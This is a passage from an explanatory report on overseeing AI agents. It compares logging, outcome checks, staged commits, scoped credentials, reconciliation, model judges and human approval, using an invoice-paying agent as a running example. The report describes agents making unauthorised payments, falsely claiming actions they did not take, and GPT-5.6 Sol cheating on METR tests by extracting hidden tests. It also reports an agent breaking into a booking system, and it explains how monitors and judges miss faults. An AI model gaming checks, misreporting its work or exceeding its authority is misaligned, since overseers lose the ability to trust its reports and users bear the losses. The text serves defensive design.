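If somebody changes entry 50, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place where that person cannot change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared ledger, for this purpose. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar design for several organisations that don't want to trust a single record-keeper, but note that it does not solve the problem of linking the organisations' records.

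A hash chain protects a log entry only after it is written. If a compromised tool reports a payment that never happened, the chain preserves the false report. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged, which is another reason to compare the agent's log with the ledger.

### Too many alerts

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Tether, the system that tracks where data goes, blocked 5% of harmless runs in one benchmark. Suppose a monitor with that error rate checked 1,000 harmless tasks and two unauthorised ones each day. It would raise 50 false alarms and, if it caught both unauthorised tasks, two real ones. A reviewer would have to open 26 alerts on average for each real problem, and might well stop reading them carefully.

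Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but may hide real cases. Ranking alerts by effect is usually better. A completed payment to a new account deserves attention before a blocked attempt to read a file, even if the monitor scores the blocked attempt as more unusual.

### The privacy cost of complete records

A more detailed log can cause more harm if it is stolen. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can contain the task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details from access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. For the customer export, logging the attachment's contents would create another copy of all 4,000 records.

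OpenTelemetry's agent conventions leave out prompts and responses unless the user opts in, and warn that this content is likely to contain personal data. An older edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also gives the size of the data as a reason to let users turn off recording. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing telemetry, suggests storing large content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the span.

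OpenAI likewise advises keeping references and decision details while limiting the stored content. For the stationery invoice, the permanent record could hold the invoice number, the policy decision, the ledger entry and a hash of the document. The document and the prompt could go into an encrypted store with restricted access and a short retention period. Deleting them later would not break the hash chain, because it contains only their hashes.

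If a company stores only a hash of an invoice, it can later confirm that a surviving copy is the one the agent read, but it can't recover the text from the hash. This matters if somebody discovers six months later that the invoice contained hidden instructions. A company might reasonably keep the full content for longer when an agent changes a bank account or signs a contract, and delete it quickly after a routine payment.

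## How outcomes can be checked

One way to check an agent's outcomes is to compare a record of its payments with what the task allowed. Accountants have long made such comparisons, and in 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney based a model of computer security on this practice.

### The Clark–Wilson model

Clark and Wilson argued that security research had concentrated on secrecy, which the armed forces needed, and neglected data integrity, which matters more to most businesses. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October about their paper, describes their policy as combining separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

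In the model, people can change important data only through approved procedures, such as "post a payment". Somebody certifies in advance that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, paying a supplier must reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. The model also has verification procedures, which test whether the data is currently valid without changing it, for example by checking that debits equal credits.

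A company can also verify the computer's figures by counting its actual stock and money, according to *Commercial Security*, an explanation of the model on the University of Cambridge's website. Separation of duties makes this comparison harder to defeat. No one may both enter new stock and check stock out, because that person could adjust both entries to hide a theft.

*Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on the model, describes the model's aim as preventing even authorised users from changing data in damaging ways. That aim suits agents well, but a state can be valid without being authorised. If the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription for $600, the ledger records the expense and the bank balance falls by the same amount, so the books still balance and match the bank. A verification procedure can detect that the renewal was unauthorised only if it also has a description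 of the task.

### A test for forty invoices

Suppose the company's American office asks its agent to pay forty approved invoices that total $120,000. The agent pays all forty and also renews the subscription, so $120,600 leaves the account. Before the work started, the company wrote a test with two conditions:

```
payments made = approved invoices   (same number, vendor and amount)
new contracts = none
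```

The second condition and the matching of individual payments may look excessive when the company could simply compare totals. A few variations show why it needs them:

| What the agent does | Total debited | Payments match? | New contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the forty invoices | $120,000 | Yes | No |
| Pays the forty and renews for $600 | $120,600 | No, one extra | Yes |
| Skips a $600 invoice and renews for $600 | $120,000 | No, one missing and one extra | Yes |
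| Pays the forty and renews, with the first payment due next month | $120,000 | Yes | Yes |

The company also has to lock the list of approved invoices before the agent starts. If the agent could add to the list, it could enter the renewal as a forty-first invoice and pass the first condition.

### GoEX and checking afterwards

The test above describes a finished state, so the obvious time to run it is after the agent finishes. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for checking agents this way, arguing that people find it easier to judge what an action produced than to judge the code or call that will produce it. They write that tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe, although they might prefer to check the process for an audit report.

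By the time an outcome is checked, any bad action has already happened. GoEX therefore relies on an undo function and on damage confinement, which limits how much harm the agent can do when an action can't be undone.

For calls to web services, GoEX looks up the reverse action in a table or has a language model write one. The call's name may not be enough to identify its reverse. For example, a function that deletes Slack messages might take the number of messages as an argument, and a wrong number would delete too many. GoEX records whether each new reversal worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. This limit is reasonable for a Slack message but much less so for a large payment.

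For databases, GoEX lets the user choose between two methods, reversal and versioning. With reversal, GoEX makes the change and later runs an opposite operation, which a model writes. It first tests both operations on a small artificial database to see whether the second cancels the first. Versioning uses the database's own transactions, which hold a change open until the user commits or discards it. This guarantees that the user can undo the change before committing it, but holding transactions open slows the database and can make other users wait. For files, GoEX offers the same choice and uses the version-control system Git to keep old versions.

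GoEX confines damage with a crude method. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies only the credentials for that service, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to a bank.

Patil and colleagues describe a working design but do not report how often its reversals succeed. Their versioning method is partly a check before the action and partly a check after it, because the user examines a finished change that the database has not yet committed. Much of the later work has tried to extend this method to effects outside a database.

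### Dry runs and previews

In a dry run, a service processes a request without carrying it out and reports whether it would have succeeded. Patil and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, already offer dry runs. They suggest that services should also return a preview of the state an agent's request would produce, so that a user can approve it.

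A good preview of the renewal would show the bank balance falling by $600 and the signing contract ending a year later. The payment system can predict the first change but has no information about the second, which happens in the supplier's system, so the company would also need a preview from the supplier.

A preview can also go out of date. If a colleague pays one of the forty invoices by hand after the dry run, the agent's payment becomes a duplicate even though the preview was correct. The system that commits the payment therefore has to check the invoice's status again.

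### Staging a whole task

Previewing calls one at a time gives the company forty-one separate previews. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead holds back the effects of an entire task and checks them together. The system applies file changes to a temporary copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds external actions, such as messages, in an outbox, and records which results the agent used to produce each change or message.

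Cordon commits the task only if three conditions hold:

`commit → task is valid, external effects are still in the outbox, and file changes can be reversed`

"Valid" means that the combined effects comply with the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the check fails, Cordon discards the temporary copy and cancels the messages.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal steps, but Cordon's record connects the secret to the message. In another, a clean-up command stays inside the folder where the agent may work but deletes far more files than policy allows. Cordon can count the deletions before any of them takes effect.

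Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent committed a harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the commit, while Cordon stopped all 45. The gap would probably be smaller in an independent test, because the researchers built the workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses and tested imitations of the other defences' strategies. The result still supports the narrower point that some violations can be detected only by a check that covers several steps.

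Staging works well for the forty invoices because no payment depends on the result of another. Staging is harder when the agent needs a real reply before it can continue, such as a confirmation number from a hotel. The agent would have to stop and ask for part of the task to be committed early. Cordon also can only stage actions it receives. It rejects tools that cannot describe their effects, or records their use as a violation, but a renewal made through an unmonitored browser would never enter the outbox.

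Even when the payments are released together, some can go through without the rest. For example, the bank could accept twenty and then go offline. Cordon records which effects it has released and resends one only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Authority from an approved change

Even when an effect is held back, the agent still has a credential that could produce other effects. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, May 2026) proposes that an agent should have no standing authority to make important changes. Its system creates authority for each change after reviewers approve it.

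The agent first proposes a change, such as shutting down a particular server. The system adds current information about the server, applies the company's policies and produces a structured record called a Justification Proof. This is not a mathematical proof. It states the proposed change, the evidence and policies behind it, the risk, and the most authority that the system may issue:

`boundary = (action, resource, time limit, conditions)`

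Several evaluators then review the same record. Some apply policy, some check dependencies, and one simulates the effect. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, and for protected resources some evaluators have a veto. If the change passes, a broker issues a temporary credential that permits only actions within the boundary. For the server, the credential permits one shutdown within five minutes, and only if the server is no longer receiving traffic. The broker checks the traffic again just before the shutdown.

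The company could approve forty invoice changes of the form "invoice 2207 moves from approved to paid". None of the resulting credentials would work for the renewal. The agent could propose the renewal as a separate change, and the reviewers would then have to notice that it creates a contract.

He and Yu tested the design with 10,000 artificial changes, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a policy check that left the agent's standing credentials in place let 336 through. A decision took 58 milliseconds on average. The unsafe cases came from five known types of fault and the system had a check for each, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

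Tests that remove parts of the system are more useful. With a single evaluator, 61 of 200 malformed reviews would have led to approval. Without the temporary credentials, all 300 attempts to use an approval for something else could have gone ahead. This is good evidence that an approval should limit the credential as well as appear in a log.

The system stores the observed outcome with the approval, but the published procedure never compares the two. If shutting down the server also stopped another service, the record would contain the evidence, but the procedure would not raise an alarm.

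### A payment that times out

Even when an approval specifies an action exactly, the agent may carry it out the wrong number of times. Suppose the agent sends one of the forty payments, for $3,000, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the first attempt succeeded and the agent tries again, the supplier receives $6,000 from one approval.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long tasks, treats a retry as safe only if repeating the action has no further effect, the receiving system removes duplicates, or there is evidence that the first attempt did not run. Payment services often remove duplicates by using an idempotency key, a unique value attached to a request. If a request arrives twice with the same key, the service returns the first result and makes no second payment. This protection fails if the agent writes a new request and the harness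 gives it a new key.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, call the general problem the authorisation-effect gap. Most systems check authority when they admit a request, but the request can change afterwards, the provider's data can change, and a reply can go missing. Their protocol keeps the approval open until the outcome is known. It has three rules:

- At the commit, the request must exactly match the one the user approved, and the provider's current state must still meet the conditions of the approval.
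- While the outcome is uncertain, the approval stays reserved and the system cannot issue a replacement.
- The approval closes only when the provider reports a final result, or when there is certified evidence of no effect and a block on late delivery.

Three earlier checks connect the approved request to the agent's session, reserve one use of the approval and claim that use just before the request leaves. Together, these steps aim to guarantee that

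`effects charged to one reservation ≤ 1`

The block on late delivery matters because a missing payment may only be delayed. A lookup could correctly find no payment, and the original request could still arrive a minute later.

| What happened to the first request | Careless retry with a new key | AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Payment made, reply lost | Two payments | Finds the first payment and does not retry |
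| Request delayed | Two payments once the first arrives | Cancels the first at the provider, then permits one replacement |
| Request never arrived | One payment | Blocks the first from arriving later, then permits one replacement |
| Provider cannot establish what happened | One or two payments | Keeps the approval reserved and permits no retry |

The middle two rows require a provider that can identify the original request, cancel it in a way that rules out later delivery, report its final status reliably and keep that status for long enough. If the provider lacks these functions, AID-Guard leaves the payment unresolved until a person investigates. This avoids a double payment but may leave a supplier unpaid.

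### What AID-Guard's tests found

Tong and colleagues tested the protocol on a controlled local system, on the payment service Stripe and on the email service Resend. The Stripe tests ran in Stripe's test mode, so no money moved.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 single changes to requests, credentials or evidence | No unauthorised effect |
| 210 Stripe trials, including repeated and conflicting requests | All matched the results set out in advance |
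| 30 Stripe payments cancelled and then replaced | One replacement each, with no duplicates |
| 30 simultaneous attempts to confirm and cancel a Stripe payment | Cancellation won every time, with no charge |
| 10 crashes after Stripe had cancelled a payment | No replacement until a lookup confirmed the cancellation |
| 10 cancelled and replaced emails at Resend | One email delivered each time |

These are good results for the failures the researchers created, but they do not cover every order in which messages can arrive. For example, the payment never beat the cancellation in the thirty races. Resend keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, so it does not protect against duplicates that arrive later.

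The tests also leave some doubt about how much AID-Guard itself helps prevent duplicates. In a separate test, Tong and colleagues removed the single-use limit or the block on late delivery, and no extra effect occurred because the provider's own protections still worked. Removing the check at the commit let altered requests through. The evidence is therefore stronger for matching the request at the commit than for the recovery rules.

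In another experiment, the researchers took actions from four systems, three of which were existing defences, and applied 20 attacks to those actions after they had been approved. Without AID-Guard, the attacks produced 12 unsafe effects and four duplicates, and the provider rejected the other four. AID-Guard blocked all 20 attacks and allowed the eight legitimate requests. This suggests that it can add protection to a defence that checks proposed calls.

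AID-Guard severely reduced the number of ordinary tasks that models completed on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The number fell from 41 to 20 out of 48 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. In 144 attack runs per model, the attacks caused one unsafe effect with DeepSeek and seven with Qwen without protection, and none with AID-Guard. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, also prevented every unsafe effect with DeepSeek, and the model still completed 41 tasks.

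To test the case where an attacker completely controls the agent, the researchers submitted 44 attacks directly to the checkpoint. AID-Guard blocked all of them and accepted 44 matched legitimate requests. Marking text in a prompt cannot help in this case, because the attacker does not need to influence a model's output.

Exact matching caused most of the lost work. Of the 38 tasks that failed only under AID-Guard, in 33 the agent called a permitted function with arguments that differed from the approved ones. In a later run, a looser form of approval that accepted certain variations and allowed three uses raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 with DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 with Qwen. No attack succeeded in that run's 864 attack episodes.

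The approved lists came from the benchmark's own correct answers, so the tests assume that somebody has already written a nearly perfect approval. AID-Guard does not judge whether the approval is sensible, so if the list of forty invoices mistakenly included the renewal, it would make sure that the agent renewed exactly once.

The prototype is also slow. A protected request took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. Recovery averaged 10 seconds after a lost reply and 14.5 seconds when the system had to confirm that nothing had happened. Those delays are acceptable for paying invoices, though probably not for an agent that makes hundreds of small edits.

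### Final-state tests and reconciliation

Once the agent has finished and any pending payments have settled, the company can run a final-state test by checking its two conditions against the real records. The records contain forty-one payments and forty invoices, so the first condition fails.

The second condition is harder to test. If the agent renewed the subscription on the supplier's website, the company's contract register would not update automatically, so the check "new contracts = none" would pass. The test has to query the signing service for the subscription's end date or search for the confirmation email.

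Reconciliation compares two records that different parties keep, which makes it the modern version of counting the stock. The usual example is to match the company's ledger with the bank's statement. It can find problems that a test of the ledger alone would miss:

| Event | Ledger | Bank or card statement |
|---|---|---|
| Forty invoices paid correctly | 40 payments | 40 debits |
| Agent renews with a card saved on the supplier's website | 40 payments | 41 debits |
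| A retry pays one invoice twice, but the ledger records one payment | 40 payments | 41 debits |
| Bank rejects a payment after the tool reports success | 40 payments | 39 debits |

The second and third rows show the same mismatch, so someone still has to examine the extra debit. Reconciliation also depends on when the other record arrives. A bank may report a debit within minutes, while a card statement might not arrive until the end of the month.

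### Rollback and compensation

An unauthorised effect still has to be removed after it is found. Rollback restores an earlier state, whereas compensation only offsets the effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

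The $600 payment fails at least two of these conditions. Deleting the ledger entry would not bring the money back, because the supplier has to return it. The supplier has also already extended the contract in response to the payment.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how easily their effects could be reversed. Of the 203 that did more than read data, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes disclosures to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and a reviewer using AI agreed with only 75 of 148 and rated 67 more severely. The proportion is therefore uncertain, but it gives little reason to assume that most actions can easily be undone.

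Rollback can also destroy legitimate work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then someone else made a separate change. Restoring the agent's saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state and erased the other person's work. Merging the two versions preserved both changes when they were in different paragraphs, but a person had to handle overlapping edits. In a similar database test, dropping a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added later.

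If a harness restores an agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent's context no longer contains the payment, and the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible effects so that a restored agent does not repeat them. ACRFence works only if someone has correctly marked those effects as irreversible.

Compensation has a longer history in databases than in AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the saga, a method that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that can undo its side effects. SagaLLM applied this method to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *RAC* argues that a recovery can introduce a new error because SagaLLM relies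 on a language model to find the right compensation.

Choosing the compensation before permitting the action is safer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Compensation is harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have used the result that another is trying to reverse.

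Few agent systems include any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### The $600 renewal at each stage

The methods catch the renewal at different times, and some catch it only under particular conditions:

| Time | Method | What it detects | Has the $600 gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
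| Before the commit | Dry run | A $600 debit with no matching invoice, if somebody compares it with the list | No |
| Before the commit | Staged batch | A forty-first payment and a total of $120,600 | No |
| Before the commit | Approved state change | No approval exists, so no credential exists | No |
| At the commit | Exact binding | The request matches none of the forty approved payments | No |
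| After the commit | Final-state test | One extra payment, and the contract if the test reads the supplier's record | Yes |
| Later that day or month | Reconciliation | An extra debit, even if the agent bypassed the gateway | Yes |
| After detection | Compensation | Nothing new, but it may recover the money | Perhaps refunded |

The order would be different if the agent paid only the forty invoices but a $3,000 payment timed out and went through twice. The staged batch would look correct, because the duplicate would not exist until after the batch was released. AID-Guard's rules are meant to prevent the second payment, and reconciliation would show a total of $123,000.

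A mistaken approval is harder to catch. If the renewal is already on the approved list, a reviewer might spot it in a preview. If no reviewer does, only the contract condition can fail, and only if the test can read the supplier's record.

Suppose the company finds the renewal and the supplier refunds the $600. The net amount paid is $120,000 again, so a test of the total would pass. But the bank statement now has forty-two entries, one of them a credit, and the subscription may still run for another year. The company has to cancel the contract separately and confirm the new end date with the supplier.

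## Whether outcome checks can replace permissions

The strong claim for outcome-based control is that outcome checks can replace permissions. For example, an invoice agent with access to every system and no payment limit would be easy to set up, and a company might accept that if the company could reliably catch every bad result. Few people defend the claim in full, and even GoEX, which was designed around checking results afterwards, withholds credentials that a request doesn't need. Testing the claim still helps identify which jobs only permissions can do.

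The argument has five premises:

1. The company can specify the acceptable outcome in advance.
2. It can observe the outcome and attribute it to the agent.
3. The check finishes before any harm occurs, or somebody can undo the harm.
4. The agent cannot satisfy the check without doing the work.
5. The means do not matter if the outcome is right.

The company can drop the permissions for a task if all five conditions hold. If any condition fails, it needs another control to compensate.

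### Specifying the acceptable outcome

The test for the forty invoices needed only two conditions, but many tasks have more acceptable results than anyone thinks to list. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found examples in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and an online shop. Its designers wrote detailed policies and defined the expected result of each task, but some definitions left out legitimate alternatives. An agent that chose one of these could meet a written criterion but fail a database comparison because it had made a change. Cao and colleagues found only a few such cases, but they also point out that experts follow unwritten norms, which checks of this kind cannot cover.

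A company can list the changes it allows and refer everything else to a person. An omission from the list then causes a false alarm rather than an unauthorised change. This works for invoices because the list is short and nearly complete, but it works badly for a request such as "make our website easier to use", where almost every useful change would go to a person.

A company has to write both outcome checks and permissions in advance, but permissions require less foresight. It can forbid payments above $5,000 without knowing what a good week's payments look like. An outcome check requires the company to define a good result beforehand, which it can do for narrow, repeated tasks but not for open-ended ones.

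### Observing the outcome and attributing it

An agent's account of its work is a poor substitute for observing the outcome. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on a successor to τ-bench by agents from eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent ended by claiming an action that had not happened. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had refunded $686 when the database contained no refund.

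In the telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer could check the state independently, which may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only domain with this arrangement, so Advani does not claim to have established the cause.

These results support outcome checks, since a comparison with the expected final state exposed the false claims. But a benchmark can read its whole database, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a deployed check may not have the same privileges. For example, the company with the lapsing subscription cannot freely query the supplier's contract records.

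A company that abandoned permissions would still need to give each agent its own identity and credentials. Otherwise, it could not tell which agent had caused a bad outcome and should be stopped.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Some outcomes cannot be determined from a single run, even with complete records. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why by analysing monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and most operating-system controls do. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, not what the program will do next or what it would have done with different data.

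Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair it. His example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it blocks any attempt to send.

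Access control fits this definition because the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. The requirement "pay all forty invoices" does not fit, because after thirty payments the agent may still pay the other ten, and stopping it would not get them paid. A halting monitor can therefore block a payment outside the allowed set, but it cannot make the agent finish.

Legitimate work can also temporarily violate a rule about the final state. Suppose a payment system reduces the bank balance and then reduces the debt to the supplier. Between the two steps, the books don't balance. A monitor enforcing "the books always balance" would have to block the first step, because the run might end there. Holding both changes back and committing them together avoids the problem, but a monitor that can only halt the run can't do this.

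"No information leaked" is even harder to check. Suppose an agent knows that its company may buy a competitor, and it emails a caterer to order lunch for Thursday. The message contains nothing confidential. But if the agent would have chosen Friday had the deal fallen through, anyone who knows this can learn about the deal from the date. An agent that always orders for Thursday would produce exactly the same email, mailbox and log. Telling the two agents apart requires knowing what each would have sent in another run where the secret was different.

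For this reason, Schneider concludes that no halting monitor can enforce exactly the rule "no information flows from here to there". A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but it also blocks harmless messages. A final-state check can find a customer file in an outsider's mailbox, but the file's absence does not prove that nothing leaked.

### Finishing before the harm

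In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine this analysis by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. A company's gateway can prevent a payment that passes through it, but it can at most observe a supplier extending a contract, because that happens in someone else's system. When a check can only observe an action, its usefulness depends on whether anyone can undo the effect.

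Companies can make more effects reversible than they do now. Measures such as delaying deletions, as Railway does, and staging payments let them reverse many changes to records they control.

Outcome checks cannot guarantee that an agent will not disclose information it already has. Peter Vincent, chief technology officer of the security platform Outerlimit, compares relying on them to giving someone your card details but insisting on approving every purchase. The person can still keep the details or pass them on, so Vincent calls control at that stage "damage limitation". He has a product to sell, but his argument does not depend on it. Only limiting access can guarantee that an agent will not disclose a record, because the agent never receives it.

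### Passing the check without doing the work

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

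METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
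|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last row shows what happens when an outcome check accepts a passing result regardless of how the agent got it. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary work.

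A supporter of outcome checks can reply that a bank statement is much harder to fake than a coding test. The model could access the hidden tests, but an agent would have to break into the bank to change its records. A company should therefore keep the check, and the evidence it uses, where the agent cannot read or alter them.

Checking an agent's work against hidden tests or a ledger is good practice, but it relies on permissions. The agent must be unable to read the tests or edit the ledger, and an outcome check cannot enforce these restrictions itself. An agent that can rewrite the evidence can make the check pass whatever it has done. This is the most serious objection to the claim that outcome checks can replace permissions, because it applies even when the company can specify the outcome perfectly.

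### Whether the means matter

Cao and colleagues also examined τ-bench runs that reached the right final state. They call a success "corrupt" if the agent broke a policy, misreported data or policy, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the user's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Excluding these runs lowered GPT-5's success rate on airline tasks from 60% to 44%, and Mistral Large 3's on retail tasks from 68% to 16%.

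A model made the initial judgements. The researchers then read all 131 airline cases it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% of them, so the problem is real. But the figures count both bad means and bad effects. A customer who receives a false account of the refund policy is affected even if the database is correct. Actions that breached policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on airline tasks, and most of the rest concerned what the agent told the customer.

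A broader definition of the outcome would therefore catch many of these cases. It would also catch Vincent's example of an agent that reportedly got its user a restaurant table by breaking into the booking system and deleting someone else's reservation, because the outcome would include the other diner's loss.

Outcome checks can't catch every improper action, however broadly the company defines the outcome. Suppose an agent refunds a customer without checking whether she is eligible, and she happens to be. The money, the records and the message to her are all correct. The company still has a reason to object, because an agent that skips the check will eventually refund someone who isn't eligible. The company could add "an eligibility check took place" to the required outcome, but it would then be checking the agent's sequence of actions rather than the result.

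### Models as judges

Where a check requires judgement, a company can use a language model as the judge. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated support desk. He took 100 correct runs and created 300 faulty ones from them, each with a single change, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. One judge, which read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the correct ones.

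Many of the faults did not change the reply. Mohammadi compared 151 of these faulty runs with the correct runs they came from, and the judge gave both runs the same verdict in every pair. A stronger model would not help, because the two inputs are identical. When he gave the judge's model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

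The same judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge flagged one every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. He used fairly small models and artificial faults, so the rates may not apply to stronger judges or real mistakes.

Advani's larger judges also did poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of the five models he tried scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as accurate. A simple classifier trained on the wording of the runs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, although it would need retraining for a different kind of work.

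*OmniStepBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. In 143 cases, a judge gave credit that the execution record did not support. Some judges accepted text that only looked like a tool call. Another model did this audit, so the exact number is uncertain.

An outcome check can also miss defects that its judge has noticed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using automatically generated conversations. In a batch of 100, people confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic gate stopped none of them. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Its form had only three headings, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's ratings and failed a conversation only for technical faults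 such as a missing reply. The company can fix most of this by adding headings and connecting them to the gate.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss an agent's failures. If 1% of the agent's results are wrong, a judge that accepts everything is 99% accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often the judge accepts wrong results, and giving the judge evidence that the agent did not use. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another, so a company that changes its agent should test the judge again.

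### People as approvers

People can use knowledge that no model has, but they approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure does not by itself show carelessness.

A test with deliberately dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that Anthropic found people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while its automatic classifier stopped 89%. The share people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to justify making automatic review the default in its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

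People did better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who reviewed actions case by case approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Participants who had written their own policies approved 67% of the excessive actions that their policies sent to them for review. The two groups may have seen different actions, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that writing a policy made people less careful. Overall, though, policies blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval.

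The difference between 13.6% and 60% is probably due largely to the number of prompts and the kind of action. Someone judging a few purchases or messages can think about each one, while a programmer partway through a long session may just want the next command to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

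Approval might work better for outcomes than for individual actions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver the user's original intent and the combined consequence of a step, and tying the approval to the exact action. For the invoice agent, the screen might read "this payment renews a contract for one year", which is much easier to judge than a vendor's name and an amount. The system would still need a way to find out that the payment renews the contract.

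### 244 alarms in 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks and 50 of them are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms, about 18%, are real. These figures are invented, but a 2% false-alarm rate is hard to rule out in practice. Mohammadi's better judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

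An error rate that seems negligible for one action can be a nuisance over a whole task. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the tool's classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions. If errors were independent, it would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless tasks with 25 actions each.

Whether five misses are acceptable depends on what they cost. Suppose the check holds flagged tasks before the commit and it costs $10 to review each alarm:

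| | Harm costs $200 to reverse | Harm is irreversible and costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check, 50 harms | $10,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Five missed harms | $1,000 | $250,000 |
| Review of 244 alarms | $2,440 | $2,440 |
| Total with the check | $3,440 | $252,440 |

The check is worth having whether or not the harm is reversible. When harm is reversible, reviewing alarms costs more than the harm the check misses, so the company should try to reduce false alarms. When harm is irreversible, misses account for 99% of the remaining cost. If the check ran after the commit, it would prevent none of the irreversible harm.

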